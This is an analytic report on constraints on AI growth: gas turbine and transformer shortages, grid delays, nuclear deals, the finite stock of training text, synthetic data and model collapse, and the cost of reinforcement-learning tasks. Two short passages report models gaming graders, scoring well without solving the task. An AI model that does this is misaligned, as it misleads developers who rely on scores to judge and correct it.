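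Gas turbines once had a clear learning curve. McDonald and Schrattenholzer's 2001 survey of energy technologies gives a learning rate of about 22% from 1958 to 1963 and about 10% from then until 1980. Combined-cycle plants later followed a less regular path. Claeson Colpier and Cornland found in 2002 that their price per kilowatt rose during the 1980s, then fell about 25% per doubling from 1991 to 1997. Changes in design and in sellers' margins probably explain part of this swing, since manufacturers are unlikely to have lost their knowledge of how to build turbines and then regained it.

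The cost of building a gas plant has risen steeply since 2022. John Ketchum, the chief executive of the American power company NextEra Energy, said in 2025 that NextEra's last gas plant cost $785 per kilowatt in 2022 and that the same plant would now cost $2,400. This is one company's account, and NextEra is also a leading builder of wind and solar farms, which compete with gas. The figures cover the whole plant, including construction labour and electrical equipment, so the turbine maker receives only part of the increase.

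Turbine prices were still rising in 2026. GE Vernova (2026), one of the three big manufacturers along with Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, told investors it had priced its orders in the first half of the year more than 20% above those of the previous quarter. Part of that increase came from selling more small turbines, which cost more per kilowatt. The company expected prices in the second half to be near the top of a range 10–20% above the late-2025 level.

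Some of the price increase is profit margin. In the second quarter, GE Vernova's power division had earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of 18.8% of revenue, up 3.2 percentage points from a year earlier. The company attributed the rise mainly to higher prices and volume. Turbines delivered in 2026 were mostly sold at older prices. If the price of a product with an 18.8% margin rose 20% and its production cost stayed the same, its margin would rise to 32%. Inflation will offset some of that gain, but prices could fall a long way before GE Vernova lost money on a turbine.

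### The order book

Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. But the company itself said only that it had signed agreements into 2031, and that by the end of 2026 it expected to be "mostly sold out" through 2030 and to have sold more than half of its 2031 production. A buyer might still have found a slot before 2031, but couldn't count on one.

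The 116-gigawatt backlog consisted of 53 gigawatts of firm orders and 63 gigawatts of slot reservations, for which customers pay a deposit. At the new production rate of 20 gigawatts a year, it would take almost six years to build. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If it makes 27 in 2029, it will have delivered about 111 gigawatts by the end of 2030, so the backlog is consistent with the delivery dates.

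A large turbine can take another 18 months to enter service after it leaves the factory, according to Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive. Customers who receive turbines in 2030 and 2031 will commission them in 2032 and 2033.

AI is only partly responsible for the queue for turbines. Data centres account for about 20% of the capacity under contract, and utilities and other traditional customers account for the rest. AI's true share is larger, because utilities buy some of their turbines to serve data centres, but a slump in AI would still leave orders from other customers.

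### Why manufacturers expand slowly

Turbine makers remember how earlier booms ended. American power companies ordered far too many gas plants around 2000, and orders collapsed when electricity demand fell short. The market was weak again in the 2010s. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world would buy about 110 large turbines a year, while manufacturers could make around 400. Siemens announced about 6,900 job cuts that November, and GE's power division announced 12,000 a few weeks later.

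A company with that history has good reason to let customers wait. If it builds a factory and the boom ends, it bears the whole cost. If it expands too little, it loses some sales but gets a higher price for the rest. GE Vernova is expanding mainly by adding machines, automation and workers in its existing buildings, and it is using customers' deposits to fund the expansion.

Suppliers and training add to the delay. The castings and forgings for the 2028 increase will start arriving in 2027. GE Vernova began hiring for its move to 20 gigawatts a year well before the machines were ready, so that new workers could train beside experienced ones. Its plan for 2030 is a 2.5-fold increase in four years, from an earlier rate of about 3 gigawatts a quarter. By comparison, TSMC expanded its advanced packaging about fivefold in two years.

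Competitors could shorten the queue. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the shortage has brought the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia back to the United States, and that all three large makers are expanding. Demand may also be easing a little, since Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes the company's orders as slower but still strong. Strazik expects supply and demand for large turbines to be balanced over the next five or six years, but a balance reached in 2031 would not help a buyer who wants power in 2028.

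### Transformers, grid connections and permits

A data centre that buys power from the grid does not have to wait for a turbine, but it faces other waits. It needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and these now take longer to arrive too. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a large power transformer took 128 weeks to arrive and cost 77% more than in 2019. It also estimated a 30% shortfall in American supply for 2025.

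The shortage seems to have continued into 2026. GE Vernova's electrification division, which makes transformers and switchgear, took in orders worth 1.7 times its revenue in the second quarter, and its equipment backlog rose 69% in a year to $41 billion. When orders exceed deliveries by that much, customers wait longer unless production catches up. The division's orders from data centres exceeded $5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

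The grid takes longest to expand. According to O'Sullivan, developers build a data centre in two or three years, while a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. New power plants face a similar wait. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in 2023 typically took about five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, up from under two years for those completed in 2008.

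Grid connection queues overstate demand, because a developer can apply in several places and build in one. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Most of that capacity can't plausibly be built soon. But grid operators still have to study the applications, so speculative projects delay real ones. Higher deposits and stricter deadlines would remove some of the speculative projects with few drawbacks.

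Regulators can also cause delays. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that, according to the IEA, slow regulation is holding up grid connections and project approvals. On-site generators also need air-pollution permits. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, started running gas turbines in 2024 before it had a permit for them. Local residents and environmental groups objected, but the county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. xAI got its power quickly, but few companies would want to rely on this method.

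Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the security company 10a Labs, reported that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion in about two years up to March 2025. These are developers' announced values, and some of the projects might have failed anyway.

Opponents of data centres often worry about electricity bills. The IEA finds that data centres can raise prices where supply is tight, because utilities must invest to serve them, but can lower prices where plants and lines have spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs. Utilities could answer this objection by charging data centres for the equipment they require, but that would not resolve complaints about noise, land or pollution.

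### Does price or delay matter more?

Take a data centre that draws 1.1 gigawatts and costs $35 billion, including its chips. If its power plant becomes $1,000 per kilowatt more expensive, the extra cost is

1,100,000 kW × $1,000 = $1.1 billion

or about 3% of the total. The IEA calculates that a site generating its own power from gas has to build 30–70% more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The same price rise would then cost $1.4–1.9 billion, or 4–5% of the total.

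To estimate the cost of delay, suppose that chips and other computing equipment make up 70% of the $35 billion and must pay for themselves in five years. Suppose also that the buildings and power equipment must pay for themselves in 15 years, and that investors require a 10% return. The computing equipment must then earn about $6.5 billion a year and everything else about $1.4 billion, not counting the cost of electricity and staff.

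| Event | Cost ($ billion) | Share of the site's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant costs $1,000 per kW more | 1.1 | 3% |
| Same, with 30–70% spare capacity | 1.4–1.9 | 4–5% |
| One-year delay, before buying the chips | 1.4 | 4% |
| One-year delay, with the chips installed | 7.8 | 22% |

For a finished site without power, a year's delay costs about seven times as much as the price rise of $1,000 per kilowatt, so the owner should be willing to pay the higher price to get power just over seven weeks sooner.

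The result is much weaker for a company that learns of the delay early enough to postpone buying chips or install them elsewhere. It loses only about $1.4 billion on the idle buildings, plus any profit the site would have made. Waiting also lets it buy better chips, since those bought a year later have recently given about 49% more performance per dollar. Delay clearly matters more than price when a company already has its chips, or when AI computing is so scarce that a working site earns far more than it needs to break even.

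The price of electricity matters little in either case. At full power the site would use 9.6 terawatt-hours a year, so raising the price from 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $480 million, or 6% of its yearly costs. AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other buyer of power equipment. For an ordinary utility, the same $1,000 per kilowatt raises the cost of power enough for households and factories to notice. Repaid over 20 years at 10%, it adds about 1.7 cents to each kilowatt-hour from a plant that runs 80% of the time.

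### Ways round the queue

Companies have several ways to get power sooner. The table compares them with a large combined-cycle plant.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | Higher | Faster, if the buyer can get them | Dozens per site |
| Gas engines | Similar or higher | Faster | Dozens to a hundred per site |
| Fuel cells | Higher | Fastest in some cases | Limited by factory output |
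| Solar with batteries and gas backup | Somewhat higher | About two years | Limited mainly by land |
| Flexible grid connection | Very low | Fast where lines have room | Potentially very large |
| Sites abroad | Varies by country | Up to about two years | Large, with political risk |

The small turbines are mostly aeroderivatives, which manufacturers adapt from aircraft engines. GE Vernova sold 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026. They can start running about six months after shipping, and some customers use them until a large turbine arrives. Each produces roughly 30–50 megawatts, so the 1.1-gigawatt site would need at least 22, and up to 62 with the largest reserve in the IEA's range. Aeroderivatives burn more fuel than a combined-cycle plant for the same output. Piston engines also run on gas and produce at most about 20 megawatts each, but a site with many engines loses little output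 when one fails.

The IEA expects on-site gas plants of all types to power 15–27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building by April 2026. Because turbines are so scarce, the agency doubts that generating power on site is reliably faster at large scale.

Fuel cells convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. In 2025 the American manufacturer Bloom Energy supplied fuel cells to a data centre for Oracle in 55 days. O'Sullivan reports that Bloom planned to be able to make 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, but that the IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. The cells' lifetime is also uncertain, and GE Vernova, which is developing its own cells, calls it the fundamental question.

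Solar panels and batteries are easier to obtain in quantity. Kyle Baranko and colleagues modelled off-grid American data centres in 2024 and put the cost of electricity at $86 per megawatt-hour from gas turbines alone, $93 with solar supplying 44% of the power, and $109 with solar supplying 90%. They estimated that developers could build such systems in about two years. For the 1.1-gigawatt site, choosing the 90% system over gas would cost an extra $220 million a year, or $1.1 billion over five years, which is again about the cost of a seven-week delay.

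The gap has probably narrowed since that study, because gas plants have become more expensive and stationary batteries, despite their price rise in 2026, still cost less than in 2024. Land is the more serious obstacle. In a sunny region, the site would need at least 3.6 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 90 square kilometres. That is possible in the deserts of the American Southwest but hardly near Washington or London.

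Flexible demand may be the cheapest option. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because operators build them to meet demand in a few peak hours. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut 0.25% of their yearly consumption, and 126 gigawatts if they cut 1%. For the 1.1-gigawatt site, these cuts are equivalent to 22 or 88 hours at full power, and would waste about $20 million or $80 million of its yearly capital costs.

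The study did not check whether local lines could carry the extra power, so its totals are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A company can pause a training run more easily than a service that customers are using, though batteries or generators could power the service for a few hours. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their grid use temporarily, and expects data centres to install 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Batteries could also smooth the power draw of AI servers, which can swing by more than half within a second.

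Companies can also build where power is easier to get. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates would have computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than half of what is planned for Hyperion by then. But foreign sites depend on US permission to export chips and on the host country's stability. The IEA notes that combatants have already targeted data centres in conflict zones.

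### Nuclear contracts

Technology companies have signed several large contracts for nuclear power, but most of the electricity they can expect before 2030 will come from existing reactors.

| Buyer | Plant | Capacity (MW) | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 | Already running |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 | Already running |
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 | Restart |
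| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 | Restart |

A contract with a running plant may keep the plant open longer, but it mostly moves electricity from one buyer to another. The two restarts would add 1.45 gigawatts, barely enough for one of the largest AI sites.

In 2024 Google agreed to buy 500 megawatts from small nuclear reactors that the start-up Kairos Power plans to build by 2035. GE Vernova is building a small reactor in Ontario and has signed early-work agreements for two more projects in the United States. Large reactors became more expensive mainly because of design changes, rework and slow construction, so the first small ones are likely to run late as well. AI companies could afford the higher price, but the contracts will add almost no supply in the next few years.

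### Will power stop AI's growth?

The best evidence that power can stop a project comes from companies that already own the chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's problem was no longer a lack of chips, and that it could have chips in inventory with nowhere to plug them in. He was describing a shortage of finished buildings near a power supply, which more power plants alone wouldn't fix.

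The IEA also expects power to slow AI down but not stop it. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, notes that the 2026 edition raised the central projection for 2030 only slightly, from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours. The agency mainly revised its fastest scenario, which it scaled back in the near term because of physical limits on construction. It sees more room for growth after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

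Researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was unlikely to hold back American AI much, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and companies can pay for expensive alternatives until one works. Growth in power capacity supports their argument, since the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every 10 months during a shortage of turbines, transformers and grid connections.

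A record shows what the best-supplied company can do, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. Companies that break records can pay for private power plants and choose among sites across the country, while a smaller company may have to wait for power. A list of completed sites also leaves out projects that never found power, so it makes the problem look easier than it is.

Power is more likely to slow AI between about 2028 and 2032 than in 2027. For now, the memory shortage limits how many chips companies can install, which gives power suppliers some time to catch up. New memory factories should open in 2027 and 2028, but many of the large turbines now on order will not be running until 2032 or 2033. If demand for AI keeps growing in the years between, companies will need tens of gigawatts from sources that can supply power sooner. Companies can afford these sources, but whether they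 get enough power will depend heavily on how quickly grid operators accept flexible customers and how many communities accept the sites.

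## Training data: a finite stock and its substitutes

New factories and power plants can eventually end a shortage of chips, memory or electricity. A shortage of human-written text is harder to end because no industry produces it in bulk for AI. Language models learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code that people wrote for other reasons. Any number of companies can train on the same page without using it up, but their training doesn't add to the supply. The total amount of text used can double without making new text cheaper or more plentiful, so Wright's law doesn't apply.

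### The size of the stock

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much public text exists and when AI companies might need all of it. They later revised their figures with data up to 2024. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

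After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the median at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from filtering experiments that models can learn well from 10–40% of it, or roughly 50–200 trillion tokens. They also assumed that training on the same text several times is as useful as having three to five times as much text. Epoch AI summarises the result as an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes the benefit of repetition, so adding it again would count it twice.

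The stock grows by somewhere between 0% and 10% a year. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection, which starts from the compute available for training. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, or weights. By a common rule of thumb, a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

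D = √(20·C/6)

where D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of operations. In the combined projection, a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. It would need about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Many companies train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run, and this would bring the date forward by about a year.

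The date when text runs out depends more on how fast training sets grow than on the size of the stock. At 2.4-fold growth a year, finding twice as much text would delay exhaustion by less than ten months. Social media and messaging apps each hold roughly another quadrillion tokens, but using both would add only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and the text belongs to several companies that are unlikely to share it.

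Paying people to write more would be extremely expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Nobody can compose original prose that fast every day of the year, so producing that many words would actually cost many times more.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

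Published training sets have grown more slowly than the projection. In the table below, the figure for Llama 3 comes from Villalobos and colleagues. The others come from the developers' reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
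|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 10 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 |

At 2.4-fold growth a year, the largest training sets would have reached 58–86 trillion tokens by 2026, depending on whether they started from the typical 10 trillion or Llama 3's 15 trillion. The largest set in the table has 33 trillion. Growth from 15 to 33 trillion in two years is about 48% a year. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2032. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, a training set would reach that size around the end of 2028.

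All of these models have downloadable weights, and the leading companies may train their private models on much more data. Even open developers reveal little about what their data contains. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases and found that 37 adequately disclosed the size of their training data, but only three disclosed its mix of subjects and two its mix of languages. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the 33 trillion tokens were written by people.

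Trends in compute still suggest that human text will run out in 2028. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundredth of the compute at which text would run out. If compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in just under three years. But companies now use part of their training compute for reinforcement learning, which needs little human text, so the date could be later.

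In 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* said public text could plausibly run out before 2027. Nothing published so far suggests it has. The 33 trillion tokens are only 11% of the effective stock, which counts repetition, but about a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable text without it.

Good text is scarcer than the totals suggest. Solar Open 2's developers started with 20 trillion tokens and discarded or condensed half. A.X K2 used less data than its predecessor, which had about 10 trillion tokens. Companies are also looking for text outside the web. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies were ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time. If a book has about 125,000 tokens, a million books would add 0.125 trillion tokens, less than 0.4% of DeepSeek's training set, so the buyers must want better text rather than more of it.

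Training text is likely to run short in some languages first. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If that share applies to tokens, the indexed web has fewer than 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering. China's government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

New human writing may also be getting harder to find. Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 a month at their peak to under 50,000 two years after the release of ChatGPT, according to Huxiu's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). Programmers now ask AI instead, so fewer of their questions and answers become public. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

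### Repeating text

The simplest substitute for new text is training on the old text again. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much this helps. Suppose a model trained four times on the same 10 billion tokens performs as well as one trained once on 31 billion different tokens. The 30 billion repeated tokens are then as useful as 21 billion new ones, so each is worth 0.7 of a new token.

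In their main experiment, tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of new ones. The value fell with further passes, and it fell fastest in short training runs. With only 5 training tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens in an eight-pass run were worth nothing on average, or did harm. With 300 tokens per parameter, they were still worth about 0.65. The number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones is roughly

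R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. In practice this was four to five passes for short training runs and about ten for the longest.

At those points, five passes over a text are worth one pass over three times as much new text, and ten are worth one pass over five and a half times as much. This agrees well with the three- to fivefold gain that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. But five passes take five times the compute of one, so each unit of useful data takes about 67% more compute than it would with new text.

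The main experiment used models of 23 to 361 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models today. In a separate test with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes through the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number barely changed when the text grew along with the model. Repetition should therefore help a company less and less if its models keep growing but its text doesn't.

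When the amount of text is fixed, adding compute eventually makes the model worse. In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves, a model trained on 500 million tokens does best with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the text, and any larger run within the range they tested would do worse. They used a single training recipe, so better methods might raise this limit. Repeating one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next hurt the model more than spreading the repeats out.

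### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the raw stock of text would make it about four times as large, but would delay exhaustion by less than two years if data use grows 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI later suggested that images, video and audio could increase the public stock tenfold or more. A tenfold increase would delay exhaustion by about 2.6 years. The estimates differ partly because there is no natural way to convert a picture into tokens. Dividing each image into twice as many pieces doubles the token count without adding any information.

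It is also unclear how much pictures teach a model about language, law or programming. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which found that training a model on an even mix of text and some other kinds of data improved its use of text. That supports some use of images and video, but doesn't show that a trillion tokens of video can replace as many tokens of good writing.

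### Text written by models

Models can write far more text than people can. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is harder to produce text that is useful for training another model.

Trinity Large is one of the biggest public examples of a model trained on synthetic text. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for it, or 40% of the 20-trillion-token mix from which the developers drew the training set. For about 6.5 trillion of these tokens, DatologyAI selected good web pages and had models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers. Rewriting gives the model several versions of the same information, which probably works better than repeating one version word for word, but it adds few new facts. The developers did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without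 the rewritten text.

Many researchers worry about model collapse, in which models get worse because they are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on. After several generations of models, much of the rare material disappears and the output becomes more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in several types of model in 2024.

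Theorists disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that simplified models must collapse if each generation's output completely replaces the real data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both could be true, since some real data may keep errors from growing without limit while flaws in the synthetic data still prevent them from shrinking further.

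Experiments with language models are more encouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily make a model worse, and that the right kind, mixed with natural text, can help substantially, though synthetic textbooks showed some signs of collapse. But the study covered only one round, and the danger comes mainly from repeated rounds. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), which examined a small Llama model's skills in school mathematics, warns that drift over repeated rounds can erode rarer skills.

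Model collapse is a danger for a company that trains on whatever models produce, but developers have good ways to reduce the risk. They can keep human text in the training data, choose which texts models rewrite, and filter the results. DeepSeek, for example, removes mass-produced pages from its web data for this reason.

Synthetic text does benefit from a learning curve, because its main cost is computing. If price-performance rises 49% a year, the cost of generating a given amount of text falls by about a third each year. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* quotes a price of $15 per million tokens for Grok 4. Even at that price, 8 trillion tokens would cost $120 million, and smaller models can rewrite web pages for much less.

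### Tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful methods more likely. The grader might run a program's tests or compare an answer with the correct one. A task comes with an environment the model can act in, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code.

Reasoning training needs very little human writing. Epoch AI reports that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human data and generated trillions of tokens, on the order of 100,000 for each human token. In board games, a model can learn without human examples because the rules determine who won. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did this by playing against itself.

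Solar Open 2 illustrates how much a model can improve without an enormous training set. Its developers used reinforcement learning on purpose-built tasks in coding, office work and software tool use. The model scored 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, compared with 3.4 for its predecessor. The developers also changed the model's design and its other training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

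Reinforcement learning has limits too. A model can learn only from solutions it sometimes finds, and Epoch AI notes that important abilities may be beyond what it can produce. A task is also useful only when some attempts succeed and others fail, because otherwise the model has nothing to compare. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that developers want the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time and may discard a task once it succeeds about 70% of the time. As models improve, they therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks.

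### What tasks and environments cost

Unlike old web pages, tasks and environments are manufactured, so they could have learning curves. The prices below come from Barber and Denain, except those for a simple website copy (SemiAnalysis) and an automatically generated environment (*The Training Grounds*, 2026).

| Product | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| Very complex software task | Up to $20,000 (rare) |
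| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Environment written automatically by AI | About $4 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. These prices are snapshots from around 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether tasks are getting cheaper. Estimating a learning rate would require prices for comparable tasks over several years and the number of tasks produced.

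The price of a task could fall, because one copied website can support hundreds of tasks and AI can write more of the code. But the $4 environments and the $300,000 ones are very different products, and developers need harder tasks each year, so the price could also rise even if companies became much better at making tasks of the same difficulty. The cost of a given improvement in the model would be a more useful measure, but it depends on the model as well as on the task.

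Expert labour could also slow the decline. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work, partly because contractors may use AI to write the tasks. Models also find ways to score well without solving the problem, so builders have to test and repair each grader many times. One founder said the difficulty of expanding without losing quality limited the company's revenue. Higher prices may therefore increase the supply of tasks only slowly.

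### Trading data for compute and expert labour

All these substitutes except images and video turn a shortage of text directly into demand for compute. Repetition takes more training passes, synthetic text needs models to write it, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task. Mechanize estimates that attempting a typical task 64 times in each of five training runs costs $480, based on $1.50 for a 100,000-token attempt at Grok 4's price. It expects the compute spent on a typical task to rise about fivefold within a year, which would bring the cost to $2,400.

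Mechanize sells training environments and wants to persuade companies that cheap tasks are a false economy. Whether this is true depends on the cost of compute. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are useless and every $2,000 task works.

| Compute per task | Cost per useful task, buying $200 tasks | Cost per useful task, buying $2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $480 | $1,360 | $2,480 |
| $2,400 | $5,200 | $4,400 |

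As companies use more compute on each task, it makes sense to spend more on experts too, though compute is still the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite reports that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. The companies differ in size, but environments clearly cost much less than compute.

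Cheaper chips may not be enough to reduce the cost of each attempt. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI finding that models' transcripts have been getting five times longer each year. At that rate, the cost per attempt would rise about 3.4-fold a year, even with a 49% yearly gain in price-performance. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods, by contrast, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 2.5-fold a year, but nobody knows how much of this comes from using less data.

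### Fields without checkable answers

Programming and mathematics benefit most from these substitutes because a computer can check many of the answers. Even in programming, tests can confirm that code works without showing that it is well designed or easy to maintain. Legal strategies, history books and advice to a grieving friend are much harder to grade. Developers can use another model to judge the answers, but the model in training may learn to get higher scores without giving better answers.

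Training on checkable tasks may help with other work, but one environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. *The Training Grounds* also warns that an agent trained only on tasks with known answers never learns to reason under ambiguity. Fields that depend on judgement will therefore probably need more expert-written examples and reviews, which take skilled people's time.

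In experimental science, answers can often be checked, but only in a laboratory or a clinical trial. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on databases of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. A model for a less studied kind of molecule would need similar measurements, which may take years to collect, however much compute is available.

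## What separates a pause from a lasting stall

The four inputs to AI show several kinds of stall at once. Older technologies give some indication of which kinds end. The table compares twelve episodes from the AI inputs and older technologies.

| Measure | Earlier progress | Onset and length | Main cause | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, cost per watt | Fell 8.9% a year, 1980–2001 | 2004, about five years | Silicon shortage | Yes, in 2009 |
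| Lithium-ion batteries, pack price | Fell every year, 2010–2021 | 2022, one year | Expensive lithium and other materials | Yes, in 2023 |
| Combined-cycle gas plants, price per kilowatt | Gas turbines fell about 10% per doubling, 1963–1980 | 1980s, about ten years | Probably design changes and margins | Yes, by 1991 |
| AI chips, performance per dollar | Rose about 32% a year from the early 2010s | 2023, about 18 months | Gap between chip generations | Yes, in late 2024 |
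| Coal-fired electricity, cost per kilowatt-hour | Fell about 3% a year, 1902–1970 | 1970, at least 36 years | Efficiency limit, coal prices, dearer plants | Not by 2006 |
| American and French reactors, overnight cost | Fell briefly in the United States | Around 1970, decades | Changing designs and rules, slow site work | No |
| Chinese reactors, overnight cost | Halved by the early 2000s | Early 2000s, about 20 years | One-time saving from local suppliers used up | No |
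| Processors, clock speed | Rose about 40% per generation | Mid-2000s, about 20 years | Leakage and heat | No |
| Transistors, cost each | Fell roughly in line with Moore's law until 2012 | About 2012, length disputed | Dearer wafers, perhaps higher margins | Unclear |
| DRAM, long-run price | Fell about 36% a year | About 2010, slowed to 12–15% a year | Capacitors hard to shrink | No |
| DRAM, price since 2025 | Fell 12–15% a year in the 2010s | 2025, over a year so far | Demand for HBM, few new factories | Not yet |
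| Gas plants, cost per kilowatt since 2022 | Fell 25% per doubling, 1991–1997 | 2022, four years so far | Full order books, dearer construction | Not yet |

Four of these episodes ended and four have lasted for decades. Most of those that ended had causes that companies could remove by increasing production or releasing the next product, as when silicon makers built plants and Nvidia shipped Blackwell. New factories could not raise the efficiency limit of a steam cycle or stop tiny transistors from leaking, and those stalls lasted. The reactor stall is harder to explain, because no physical law made builders place steel and concrete more slowly each decade.

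People living through a price rise usually expect it to end. Industry experts were right to expect this for solar panels, but forecasters underestimated American reactor costs for decades. A general expectation that prices will stop rising is therefore poor evidence of a pause, and a specific cause that someone is already removing is much better evidence.

### Complex and customised products

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) explains differences in learning rates by how complex a product's design is and how much builders must customise it for each site or buyer. Each feature has three levels. Solar modules are Type 1 because they are simple and standardised. Products that are highly complex or fully customised are Type 3, and those in between, such as wind turbines, are Type 2.

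Complexity here depends on how the parts affect each other, as well as how many there are. In an interview with Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested testing for it by asking whether changing one part means you have to change others, and whether you know how. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart if nothing else is changed.

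Complex products improve slowly partly because engineers get few chances to try changes. According to IIT Delhi's summary of the paper, highly complex technologies are very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. An improvement to a reactor has to wait for the next reactor, which may be in another country. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* suggests that a reactor can take ten years from feasibility study to start-up. At that pace, thirty years allow only three rounds of trial and error. Engineers at a module factory can try a change and see the result far sooner.

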